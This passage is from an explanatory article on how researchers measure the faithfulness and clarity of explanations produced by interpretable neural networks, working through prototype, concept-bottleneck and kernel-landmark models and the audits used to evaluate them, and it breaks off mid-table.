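# Measuring the faithfulness and clarity of explanations from interpretable neural models

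## What do faithfulness and clarity mean for a network built to explain itself?

An interpretable neural model is a neural network designed to produce an explanation as part of making its prediction. An ordinary network turns a photograph or a sentence into an output using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason off those numbers. Researchers have tried to supply reasons in two ways. Some leave the network as it is and apply a separate method after training to estimate what mattered to its output, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Others redesign the network so that the prediction has to be computed from something a person can inspect, such as a comparison with a known example or a score for a named feature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews these redesigned networks and lists their other names: ante-hoc,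 inherently interpretable, and explainable by design.

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, and clear if a person can understand it and use it correctly. Building the explanation into the network helps with faithfulness, though less than one might expect. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored image patches. They argued that post-hoc pictures do not show how a network reaches its decision, whereas ProtoPNet computes its class scores from the same comparisons it displays.

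In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim that needs proof, and testing built-in explanations as strictly as post-hoc ones. Their example is attention, the weights by which a language network mixes information from different words. Some researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. The weights do help compute the prediction, but a component can do that and still play a different role from the one its display suggests.

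### The forms a built-in explanation takes

Some networks give a training example as the reason for a prediction. The network in Croce, Rossini and Basili (2019), *Auditing Deep Learning processes through Kernel-based Explanatory Models*, sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. It assigns "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" to the class Location, and the explanation is that the question resembles "What is the capital of California?", a training question of the same class. Inside the network, a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, compares each new question with 500 training questions known as landmarks. The later layers receive only information derived from those scores. Croce and colleagues call the network's explanatory capability native and the explanation itself a post-hoc mechanism. Both descriptions fit, since the comparison with landmarks is part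 of every prediction but a separate backward calculation picks out the landmark to show.

A prototype is a learned reference pattern, usually shown as an image patch. ProtoPNet's explanation for a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow is that the head looks like a prototype head of that species and the wing bars look like prototype wing bars. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the best-matching patch of the photograph scores 3.954 against the clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a close relative. The network classifies the bird using a weighted sum of such scores.

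Concept bottleneck models use human-named concepts instead of image patches. Such a network first scores each concept, say 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "red wing", and then predicts the bird's species from those scores. A person who sees that the beak is actually straight can correct the score and check whether the prediction changes.

A rationale is a subset of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. If a network marks a film review as negative, the rationale might be the words "plot is dull". For networks that process graphs, meaning data made of nodes and links, the rationale is a subgraph, such as the few atoms and bonds that supposedly make a molecule toxic.

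### Faithful, plausible, clear

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that many authors had treated as one. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

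A more recent definition, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), refers to the model's behavior for a particular input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg's refers to its reasoning. Anyone can test behavior by changing the input and watching the output, while "reasoning" has no agreed meaning for a network. But two models might behave alike on every input tried and still arrive at their outputs differently. For most purposes, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did to reach its output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that any such definition leaves choices open, which is why two measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

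Clarity, a third quality, is how well people can understand an explanation and use it correctly. It differs from plausibility because a reader can understand an explanation and still find it absurd.

A toy example pulls the three apart. Imagine a classifier for film reviews that looks for two words. It adds 4 points if the review contains "DVD" and 1 point if it contains "dull", and it marks the review as negative at 3 points or more. (Perhaps many of the bad reviews in its training data came from a site that sold DVDs.) The review "A dull film, even on DVD" gets 5 points and comes out negative. Here are three explanations of that result:

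- "The review calls the film dull." This is clear and plausible, and it is unfaithful. Without "dull" the review still has 4 points and stays negative; with "dull" as the only evidence it would have 1 point and come out positive.
- "The review contains the word DVD." This is clear and faithful. It is also implausible, and a reader may well conclude that the explanation is broken.
- "4·x₈₈₁₂ + x₃₁₀₇ ≥ 3", where the subscripts are positions in a vocabulary file that the reader does not have. Every symbol is true of the classifier, so the explanation is faithful, and it is of no use to anyone wondering what would happen if the reviewer had mentioned a cinema instead.

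A vocabulary file would rescue the third explanation here. With forty thousand terms in the formula it would not.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing them how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. However, the highlighted words played no special part in the model's output, so users learn when the model is right but nothing about how it works.

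Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and for some input it will differ from what the model did. Anyone who searches long enough can find such an input and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A counterexample then counts against the explanation of one prediction, and many are needed to reject the method.

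Each form of explanation commits its designer to a different claim, and so a different finding would refute it.

| Form of explanation | Claim about the model | Finding that would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Cited training example | The input's similarity to this example raised the score of the predicted class | With that similarity set to zero, the score is no lower |
| Prototype | One part of the image resembles the stored patch, and that resemblance raised the class score | The resemblance score depends as much on the rest of the image as on the marked part |
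| List of concepts | The label follows from the listed scores, and each score reflects the feature it names | The listed scores do not determine the model's label, or the "curved beak" score stays the same with the beak covered |
| Rationale or subgraph | The selected words, or nodes and links, were enough for the prediction, and the prediction depended on them | The selection alone yields a different prediction, or the prediction stays the same without it |

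Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, report that ProtoPNet and the networks derived from it localize to the entire image, not to the small patches they display. For concept models, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, distinguish two failures that match the two halves of the claim in the table. The label may rest on information that the listed concepts do not express, or it may rest on the concept scores alone while the network computes "curved beak" from signs of the species elsewhere in the picture. In the second case, the beak score represents something different to the network than to the person correcting it, so the correction may not have the intended effect. Deletion tests, which remove the cited evidence and record the change in the output, are a common way to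 check the claim in the last row, though a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Why there is no answer key

A test of accuracy compares predictions with an answer key. Bird photographs have one, because each picture is labeled with its species. Explanations usually have nothing comparable, even though every weight and operation in the network can be read. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) argue in *FunnyBirds* that the model itself is the perfect account of what causes its output, but is too complex to comprehend. Any explanation that a person can use is therefore a simplification. To mark it right or wrong, we would have to know which simplification is the right one, and we can't determine that from the weights alone.

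Asking people to rate an explanation's faithfulness does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can judge whether an explanation looks sensible, but that depends on the model as much as on the explanation. Suppose a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model, highlights a branch but not the bird. The model may rely on the branch, in which case the map is right, or on the bird, in which case the map is wrong. A map that highlights the bird could also mislead, since a faulty map can make a faulty model look sound. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe the four combinations of sound or faulty model and sound or faulty explanation. They conclude that a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion only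 when both are sound.

There is some evidence that people misjudge faithfulness when they rely on their eyes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier demonstration that heat maps for image classifiers can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map can therefore mistake it for the reason the classifier identified a bird.

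Researchers can partly establish what a correct explanation should contain by building the test material themselves. Hesse and colleagues, for example, render artificial birds whose beaks, wings and feet they can remove one at a time. They still have to assume that a part-by-part explanation is the right kind of simplification.

### Twelve properties and a count of who checks them

Without an answer key, researchers test for properties that a good explanation ought to have. Nauta and colleagues collected twelve of these from the literature, and five come up repeatedly in work on interpretable networks. Correctness is their word for faithfulness, which they describe as "nothing but the truth". Completeness is how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers. Compactness concerns the explanation's size, which matters because people can hold only so much in mind. It conflicts with completeness,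 since a printout of every weight would be complete but unreadable. Contrastivity means that an explanation distinguishes between outcomes, so the reasons for "clay-colored sparrow" should not fit "Brewer's sparrow" equally well. Consistency means that identical inputs receive identical explanations. Some researchers extend it to two copies of a network trained from different random starting points, provided that both follow the same reasoning. Nauta and colleagues list plausibility separately so that it isn't mistaken for correctness.

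They then examined 312 papers, published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve leading conferences, that each introduced a method of explanation. In 33 percent of them, the only evidence was anecdotal, consisting of a few examples that looked convincing. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58 percent. Studies with human participants appeared in 22 percent, and fewer than a quarter of those, about 16 papers, recruited experts in the relevant field. Hesse and colleagues cite the review as showing that a third of papers lack sound quantitative evaluation, but that figure matches the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence. The share with no quantitative evaluation was 42 percent. Of the papers that measured any of the twelve properties, 73 measured only one, often plausibility.

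Some authors justified skipping the measurement by saying that their architecture was interpretable by design, so there was nothing to evaluate. Jacovi and Goldberg reject that inference.

The count stops at 2020, and Nauta and colleagues already saw quantitative evaluation becoming slightly more common. Metrics have multiplied since. For prototype networks alone, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, implemented 22 metrics, 13 of them new. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 relevant publications into 41 groups, but found no standard protocol and no consensus on which metrics to use.

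### The bird photographs

Much of the evidence on prototypes and concepts comes from CUB, a dataset described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Crowd workers drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts, and answered 28 questions about its appearance. The questions yield 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly color. Five workers located each part, and the dataset records the median of their clicks.

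These labels make CUB unusually convenient for testing explanations. A researcher can check whether a patch that a network displays as "head" lies on the bird's head, or whether a worker also saw the curved beak that a network reports. But the labels describe only the bird, so a researcher cannot tell from them alone whether the head or beak affected the prediction. Caltech, which distributes the dataset, warns that some CUB pictures also appear in ImageNet, a large photograph collection often used for the initial training of image networks. ProtoPNet starts from ImageNet training, so its accuracy on CUB may be partly due to test pictures that were already in that training data.

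Concept bottleneck models mostly use a processed version of CUB that keeps 112 of the 312 attributes. Saralajew and colleagues explain that this version sets the attributes by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same list. A photograph is therefore labeled with a leg color even when a branch hides the bird's legs.

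## How are the analogies given by kernel-based networks judged?

Croce and colleagues had no answer key for the analogies from their question-sorting network, so they asked people to judge them. Each annotator read a question, the class that the network gave it and an analogy with a training question, then decided whether to trust the prediction. The annotators decided correctly between 85 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the task and the form of the explanation. The value of this result depends on how the network arrives at an analogy and what other information the annotators had.

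### From a sentence to a list of similarities

In *Deep Learning in Semantic Kernel Spaces*, Croce, Filice and colleagues (2017) introduced the Kernel-based Deep Architecture, the design behind the question-sorting network. It begins with grammar. A parser converts each sentence into a tree, and a tree kernel compares two sentences by counting the fragments that their trees share. Rossini, Croce and Basili (2019), in *On the Readability of Kernel-based Deep Learning Models in Semantic Role Labeling*, write the basic version as a double sum:

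K(T₁, T₂) = Σ Σ Δ(n₁, n₂)

The sums run over every pair of nodes, one from each tree, and Δ is the number of matching fragments that start at both nodes.

The tree for the phrase "the dog" has a noun phrase at the top, a determiner and a noun below it, and one word under each of those. If a fragment that includes one child of a node must include all of that node's children, the tree has six fragments. Four are the noun phrase with both words, with only "the", with only "dog", and with neither, and the other two are the determiner with its word and the noun with its word. The tree for "the cat" shares three of them (the noun phrase with only "the", the noun phrase with neither word, and the determiner with "the"). Dividing three by six, the number of fragments each tree shares with itself, gives a similarity of 0.5.

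Longer sentences have billions of possible fragments. The kernel gives the same number as a dot product over all of them, without listing them.

Exact matching treats "cat" as no closer to "dog" than "Tuesday" is, so Croce, Filice and colleagues use smoothed kernels. These compare words by their vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from how people use each word, so related words match in part. For questions, the kernel also combines a word with the word it depends on. In "What instrument does Hendrix play?", it compares "instrument" together with "play".

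The network's input is a list c of kernel scores, one for each landmark. The landmarks are a random sample of the training sentences. Since some landmarks resemble each other, their scores overlap, and the next step, the Nyström projection, adjusts for the overlap. It uses a table W of the landmarks' similarities to one another. A standard factorization splits this table into W = U S Uᵀ, where the columns of U are independent directions in which the landmarks vary and S holds the size of each direction. The projected vector is

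x̃ = c U S^(−1/2)

and the dot product of two projected sentences approximates their original kernel score.

As an example with invented similarities, suppose the two landmarks are "What is the capital of California?" and "What is the population of Mozambique?", with a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 1 to themselves. The directions then have sizes 1.6 and 0.4. If a question about the capital of Zimbabwe scores 0.9 against the California landmark and 0.5 against the Mozambique landmark, then c = (0.9, 0.5), which the projection turns into (0.78, 0.45). The projection turns the California question into (0.89, 0.45). The dot product of the two projected vectors is 0.90, which matches the original kernel score. For two sentences that are not landmarks, the dot product only approximates the kernel score.

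The landmarks were first used to save computation, and a year later they were used as explanations. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reached 95.0 percent accuracy on the question task with the full kernel, but it had to compare each new question with 3,873 training questions. The kernel-based network reached 94.3 percent with 600 landmarks and 88.5 percent with 100.

After the projection, the network is ordinary. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. The last layer converts the class scores into probabilities.

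### Passing the score back to the landmarks

Each coordinate of the projected vector mixes all the landmarks, and the hidden layers mix them again. To find out which landmarks favored a prediction, Croce and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that Bach and colleagues devised in 2015 for image classifiers. It starts from the score of a class and works backward, dividing the relevance of each unit among the units that feed it. Under the version known as the epsilon rule, unit i receives from unit j the amount

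R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) × R_j

where z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, z_j is the total input to j, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If one connection adds 3 to unit j and another subtracts 1, the total is 2. A relevance of 1 at unit j then becomes 1.5 for the connection that added 3 and −0.5 for the connection that subtracted 1.

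The shares become very large when the inputs nearly cancel. For example, inputs of 5 and −4.99 receive about 500 and −499 times the relevance of unit j. Croce, Rossini and Basili (2018), in *On the Readability of Deep Learning Models*, set ε to about 10⁻⁷, which is much too small to prevent this. Some landmark scores may therefore depend on small differences between large numbers.

Suppose for simplicity that the network has no hidden layers and that its score for Location is the first projected coordinate plus twice the second. The Zimbabwe question then scores 0.78 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.68. Passing this score back through the network gives the California landmark a relevance of 2.52 and the Mozambique landmark −0.84. The Mozambique question is moderately similar to the input, but its negative relevance means that this similarity counts as evidence against Location.

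In this small network, a landmark's relevance equals how much the score would fall if its similarity were zero. This equality no longer holds in networks with hidden layers, because changing one similarity can switch hidden units on or off. Relevance is then an estimate of the landmark's influence, and checking it requires a separate experiment that removes the landmark.

Croce and colleagues offer some evidence that the relevant landmarks are more than the nearest neighbors. The questions "What was FDR's dog's name?" and "What was J.F.K.'s wife's name?" have a kernel similarity of 0.97 but belong to different classes, Entity and Human. The network's landmark for the first is a question about the name of David Letterman's dog, and its landmark for the second is a question about Darth Vader's son. The two landmarks have a similarity of only 0.49. Croce and colleagues conclude that the explanations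 depend on the trained model and not just on the similarity of the texts.

### Turning relevance into a sentence

The system filters landmarks by class before using them in an explanation, which weakens the evidence from the dog and the wife. It takes the five landmarks with the highest positive relevance and the five with the most negative. It may cite a positive landmark as support only if the landmark belongs to the predicted class, and a negative landmark as a contrast only if it belongs to another class. So a question that the network assigns to Human can only receive a Human landmark as support, whatever the relevance scores are. Picking the most similar training question within the predicted class might have led to the same dog and the same son.

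Three templates turn the surviving landmarks into text:

- The **singleton** template cites the strongest supporting landmark. "How many Admirals are there in the U.S. Navy?" asks for a Number because it recalls "How many words are there in the Spanish language?"
- The **conjunctive** template cites more than one. The question about admirals also recalls "How many sides does an obelisk have?"
- The **contrastive** template adds a landmark that counted against the prediction. "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" asks for a Number because it recalls "What is the population of Mozambique?", and not for an Entity because it does not recall "What is a fear of slime?"

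The system can also explain why a question does not belong to a class by citing a member of that class that the question does not resemble. If no landmark passes the filter, the system prints the predicted class with a message that it doesn't know why.

Suppose the network predicts Location and the five strongest positive landmarks have relevances of 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 1.9 and 0.4. If the first four are Entity questions and the last is a Location question, the singleton template cites the Location question. The reader cannot tell that four Entity questions had a stronger influence. Rossini and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that the number of landmarks the system considers governs a trade-off between being able to produce an explanation at all and staying close to the machine's inference. With four landmarks instead of five, this prediction would have no explanation.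 Croce and colleagues tried slightly different numbers of landmarks and saw no particular change in the explanations, but they did not report how often the filter discards the strongest landmark.

### The audit of 2019

For the audit, annotators gave each explanation one of five labels, each with a numerical value. Very Good (1) means the analogy is convincing and clear, and Good (0.8) means it is acceptable but less relevant. Uncertain (0) means the explanation is missing or conveys nothing useful. Bad (−0.8) means the analogy has some connection with the input but is too ambiguous to accept, and Incoherent (−1) means it makes no sense. A positive value counts as accepting the prediction, and zero or less counts as rejecting it.

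Half of the explanations came from right predictions and half from wrong ones. Audit Accuracy is the share of explanations on which the annotator made the correct choice:

Audit Accuracy = (accepted explanations of right predictions + rejected explanations of wrong predictions) / all explanations

With 100 explanations, the labels might fall as follows (the counts are invented).

| Label | Value | 50 right predictions | 50 wrong predictions |
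|---|---|---|---|
| Very Good | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Good | 0.8 | 26 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Bad | −0.8 | 1 | 15 |
| Incoherent | −1 | 1 | 8 |

The annotator accepts 46 of the right predictions and rejects 43 of the wrong ones, so Audit Accuracy is 89 percent. Croce and colleagues also compute the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. In this example, the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.78, or 0.72 if the five values replace the plain yes or no.

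Croce and colleagues ran the audit on two tasks. One was question classification on the UIUC dataset, which has 5,452 training and 500 test questions in six broad classes. With 500 landmarks, the network classified 93.6 percent of the test questions correctly. Three annotators, none of them native English speakers, each judged 300 explanations, 100 for each template. One had no technical background, one was a graduate student in language processing, and one was an expert.

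Argument classification is the task of naming the role of a phrase. In "Robot put this plate in the center of the table", for instance, "this plate" is the Theme, the thing the robot should move. The data come from HuRIC, whose roughly 650 spoken commands to a household robot contain about 1,300 such phrases. The network used 200 landmarks and reached 96.1 percent accuracy. Two auditors, both with at least graduate-level knowledge of language processing, judged about 700 explanations.

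| Task and template | Audit Accuracy | Correlation of acceptance with correctness | Correlation of label value with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, singleton | 89.3% | 0.789 | 0.761 |
| Questions, conjunctive | 84.7% | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| Questions, contrastive | 86.3% | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| Robot commands, singleton | 91.6% | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Robot commands, conjunctive | 93.4% | 0.869 | 0.819 |
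| Robot commands, contrastive | 88.4% | 0.773 | 0.787 |

The correlation in the middle column adds almost no information beyond the Audit Accuracy. When half of the predictions are right and annotators accept about half, the correlation is close to twice the Audit Accuracy minus one. For the singleton template on questions, this formula gives 0.786, and the reported value is 0.789. In the other five rows, the formula matches the reported value to within about half a percentage point.

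The last column adds information because it accounts for how convincing each explanation was. The contrastive template ranks first on questions by this measure and second by Audit Accuracy. The gaps between templates are small, though. With 100 explanations per template, each percentage for the question task has a standard error of roughly 3 points from chance, and the singleton and conjunctive templates differ by 4.6 points. The conjunctive template came last on questions and first on robot commands. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra landmarks are not always meaningful. They may be right, but these figures don't establish that one template is better than another.

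### The same explanations scored in bits

A year earlier, Croce, Rossini and Basili (2018), in *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures*, used a different score on the same two tasks. They treated each label as a degree of belief that the prediction is right: 0.95 for Very Good, 0.8 for Good, 0.5 for the middle label, 0.2 for Bad and 0.05 for Incoherent. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the annotator's belief starts at 0.5. Information gain measures, in bits, how far the explanation moved that belief toward the truth. A Very Good on a right prediction scores log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.93 bits, and a Good scores 0.68. On a wrong prediction, these labels score the same amounts, but negative.

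The 100 invented explanations above would average 0.47 bits. On the question task, where the network's accuracy was 92.6 percent, the real explanations averaged 0.548 bits for a single landmark, 0.514 for several and 0.576 for the contrastive template. On robot commands, the averages were 0.669, 0.662 and 0.667.

The change from bits to Audit Accuracy changed how uninformative explanations are scored. The 2018 scoring gives the middle label zero whether the prediction is right or wrong, while the 2019 scoring gives full credit for an Uncertain on a wrong prediction.

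Rossini and colleagues extended the approach in *Neural embeddings* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2019) to Italian robot commands. Their network had 100 landmarks and was 91.2 percent accurate on about 90 test examples. One annotator judged 144 explanations of right predictions and 48 of wrong ones. The three templates scored 0.561, 0.632 and 0.651, somewhat lower than in English.

Rossini and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven mix, and the arithmetic is partly consistent with this. When three quarters of the predictions are right, the initial belief that a prediction is right is 0.75, so a Very Good on a right prediction scores only 0.34 bits. An Uncertain on a wrong prediction now scores a whole bit, because it raises the belief that the prediction is wrong from 0.25 to 0.5. The English and Italian scores are therefore not directly comparable. The Italian sample is also narrower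 than it looks. An accuracy of 91.2 percent on 90 examples leaves about eight errors, so if the 48 explanations came from the test set, they repeatedly covered the same few errors.

Croce and colleagues' paper on readability reports a score of 0.669 for a single landmark on 64 explanations of Italian commands. Puzzlingly, the other two papers report the same score for 692 explanations of English commands. This could be a coincidence, but it makes comparisons between the papers risky, including any that rely on the readability paper's higher score of 0.784 for two landmarks.

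### What the annotators were responding to

Both scores count every correct judgment by an annotator in the explanation's favor, although annotators could also use their own knowledge. The text of each explanation includes the question and the predicted class. Anyone who reads English knows that "How many Admirals are there in the U.S. Navy?" asks for a number, and can accept the prediction without looking at the analogy. Croce and colleagues told the annotators to judge only how far they trusted the explanation, but it is hard for people to ignore an answer they already know. The 2018 scoring uses a starting belief of 0.5, which fits someone who knows the balance of the set but has not read the question. Nobody measured how well the annotators could judge the predictions from the question and the class alone.

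Some of the items were also easy. In the 2018 workshop paper, Croce and colleagues cite "What is angiotensin?", which the system does not classify as a Number because it differs from "What was Einstein's IQ?" They call this explanation correct but obvious, and of little help in finding the right class. Accepting it still raises the Audit Accuracy as much as catching a subtle error does.

Missing explanations may have helped too. Suppose that all 22 of the 100 invented explanations marked Uncertain were missing ones. Without reading any analogies, a person could accept every prediction that came with one and reject the rest. They would correctly accept 48 right predictions and reject 20 wrong ones, for an Audit Accuracy of 68 percent. Missing explanations might be expected to go with errors because the filter leaves nothing when the strongest landmarks all belong to other classes, and a network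 with such mixed evidence is probably less reliable. The absence of an explanation would then work as a crude measure of confidence. The published results group missing explanations with unhelpful ones, so they don't show how much this mattered.

An explanation can score high in any of these ways even if the cited landmark did not influence the prediction. Croce and colleagues want an explanation to be clear, to depend closely on how the system processes its input, and to help people decide when to trust it, and they say Audit Accuracy takes all three into account. But the formula uses only the annotator's choice and whether the prediction was correct. A system that ignored the network's weights and cited a similar training question from the predicted class could score just as well. When the network classified "Mexican pesos are worth what in U.S. dollars?" as a request for a Description,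 it cited "What is the Bernoulli Principle?", and all the annotators called the analogy incoherent. It would be hard to find any Description question that made a good analogy.

A faithful explanation can even lower Audit Accuracy. The dataset classes the sales tax question as Entity, so the network's answer counts as wrong. The analogy with the population of Mozambique makes that answer look reasonable, so an annotator is likely to accept it. The group's workshop paper calls the explanation "perfectly fine" because it expresses the rationale of the decision, while their readability paper calls it misleading. Both are right about different qualities, since the explanation may well be faithful but also leads people to trust an error, and only that misplaced trust affects Audit Accuracy.

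A convincing analogy can misrepresent how the network reached its answer even when that answer is right. Rossini and colleagues compare two analogies for "What year did Oklahoma become a state?", which the network correctly classifies as a Number. One uses a question about the year *Jaws* came out, and the other uses a question about the population of Mozambique. They find the *Jaws* analogy more convincing, as most people would. But if the network had relied on the Mozambique question, the *Jaws* analogy would be a false explanation of its answer.

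The audit gives stronger evidence about clarity. Annotators with different backgrounds gave similar labels (agreement was 0.82 on questions and 0.89 on robot commands), and they could evidently make sense of analogies with few words in common. One analogy links "Where is the Mall of the America?" to "What town was the setting for The Music Man?", and it is easy to see that both ask for a place. However, only one annotator in the 2019 audit had no technical knowledge, so it gives little support to the group's view that non-experts can easily interpret the explanations.

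### From a balanced set to ordinary use

Croce and colleagues suggest that people's judgments of the explanations "may even improve the overall application accuracy". Results on the balanced set cannot confirm this, because errors are much rarer in ordinary use. The network gets 468 of the 500 test questions right, so someone who accepts every answer without reading the explanations is correct 93.6 percent of the time.

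Now give the answers to the annotator from the invented example, who accepts 92 percent of right predictions and rejects 86 percent of wrong ones. This annotator catches about 28 of the 32 errors but also rejects about 37 right answers. The total comes to 458 correct decisions, or 91.6 percent, which is worse than accepting everything. To break even while catching 86 percent of the errors, the annotator could afford to reject no more than about 6 percent of the right answers. (People who knew that errors were rare would presumably reject fewer of both kinds.)

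The explanations can still help find errors. The annotator has picked out about 65 answers, and 42 percent of them are wrong, compared with 6.4 percent of all answers. If mistakes are serious and rechecking an answer is quick, this is a good way to choose which answers to recheck. But the network already produces a probability with every answer, and flagging the 65 answers with the lowest probabilities would require no annotator. The explanations are worth an annotator's time only if they help find errors that the probabilities miss.

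### Comparisons that would settle it

Each rival account of the audit predicts the result of a simple comparison. New annotators would judge the same predictions, with the same mix of correct and incorrect ones, and only the supporting material would change.

| What the annotator receives | What follows if Audit Accuracy is as high as with the full explanation |
|---|---|
| The question and the predicted class | People can detect the errors themselves, and the analogy adds nothing |
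| The question, the class and the network's probability | A single number helps as much as the analogy |
| The most similar landmark in the predicted class, by kernel score | Relevance propagation does not make the analogies more useful |
| A random training question from the predicted class | A reminder of what the class contains is enough |

The comparison with the network's probability doesn't require annotators. A researcher could choose a cutoff on separate data, accept every prediction above it, and compute the Audit Accuracy of that rule on the original explanations. If the rule scored 90 percent on the question task, the annotators' 89.3 percent would be less impressive.

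Restricting the nearest neighbor to the predicted class matters because very similar questions can belong to different classes. "What is the capital of Ethiopia?" and "What is the population of Nigeria?", for example, have a kernel similarity of 0.98 but belong to different classes. Without the restriction, the nearest landmark would often belong to the wrong class and make a correct prediction look like an error. The baseline should also supply an analogy for every prediction, or omit analogies for the same predictions as the original system. Otherwise a difference in score could come from the missing explanations.

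Later work on related classifiers does include baselines of this general kind. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites distance-based classifiers as small neural networks, applies relevance propagation to them, and reports that this outperforms several other explanation methods.

The landmark chosen by relevance comes from a calculation on the network's weights, while the nearest neighbor comes from a comparison of two sentences, so the two explanations would not be equally faithful even if people used them equally well. If people used the nearest neighbor better, a designer would have to choose between that analogy and the one with the stronger claim to describe the network.

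## Do the training examples a network cites drive its decision?

Suppose a network labels a question as a Location because it "recalls" a training question about the capital of California. This could mean that the network compared the two questions while computing its answer. It could also mean that the California question changed the network's weights during training, enough that a network trained without it would answer differently.

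A landmark can influence a decision in two ways, because the network both compares inputs with it and trains on it. Most of the training questions for the question-sorting network that Croce and colleagues audited were not landmarks. They still helped set the weights, but the system could never cite them.

To test whether a cited example affects the output through the network's comparison, a researcher removes it from the comparison and recomputes the output with the same trained network. Testing the example's effect on training requires removing it from the training data and retraining the network, usually many times.

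### Networks that decide by a vote

The comparison is easiest to check when the output is a vote over stored examples. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, introduced a network of this kind. It turns each input into a short list of numbers and measures the distance d from this list to the list for each stored training example. The example's weight in the vote is exp(−d²), which is 1 at distance zero and falls quickly as the distance grows. Then

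P(class k) = total weight of stored examples in class k / total weight of all stored examples

In *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, Wang and Sabuncu (2022) study a close relative that uses exp(−d) instead. The Nadaraya-Watson head is named after two statisticians who each published this kind of weighted average in 1964.

In an invented example, a network compares a new photograph with three stored ones. Two show clay-colored sparrows and have weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and the third shows a Brewer's sparrow and has a weight of 0.4. The weights in this example add up to 1, so the probability that the new photograph shows a clay-colored sparrow is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

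| Stored photograph | Distance | Weight | P(clay-colored) without this photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clay-colored | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B, clay-colored | 1.52 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| C, Brewer's | 0.96 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The last column uses a rule from Wang and Sabuncu. If an example holds a share w of the total weight, removing it changes the probability of its own class from p to (p − w)/(1 − w), and that of any other class from p to p/(1 − w). Without photograph A, the probability of its class is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the network would predict "Brewer's sparrow". This is A's exact effect on the vote, whereas a landmark's relevance score in a network with hidden layers is an estimate.

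Wang and Sabuncu also define an example's support influence, which is how much the network's loss (its penalty for giving the correct class a low probability) rises when the example is removed from the vote. If the bird really is a clay-colored sparrow, A has an influence of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and C has −0.51, so C was harmful. The calculation needs the correct label, so it is useful for debugging but not for explaining new predictions. In one of their cases, the network mistook a Barbeton daisy for a sunflower, and the stored images with the most weight were also the most harmful.

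Voting is about as accurate as an ordinary final layer. Card and colleagues compared the two on nine datasets, and accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on eight and by 1.4 points on the ninth.

The vote does not explain the distances. Card and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to say why the network weighted the examples as it did. If most of the clay-colored sparrows in the training set were photographed against tall grass, the network might place two pictures close together because of the grass. The displayed votes would be exactly correct, but a viewer would still credit the plumage. Removing A from the vote also does not change the distances, even though A helped train the part of the network that computes them.

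### Showing a few examples out of thousands

A complete explanation of a vote would list every stored example, which would be too long to read. Card and colleagues therefore checked how often the nearest few examples, voting without the rest, would choose the same label as the full set.

| Dataset | Nearest 1 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
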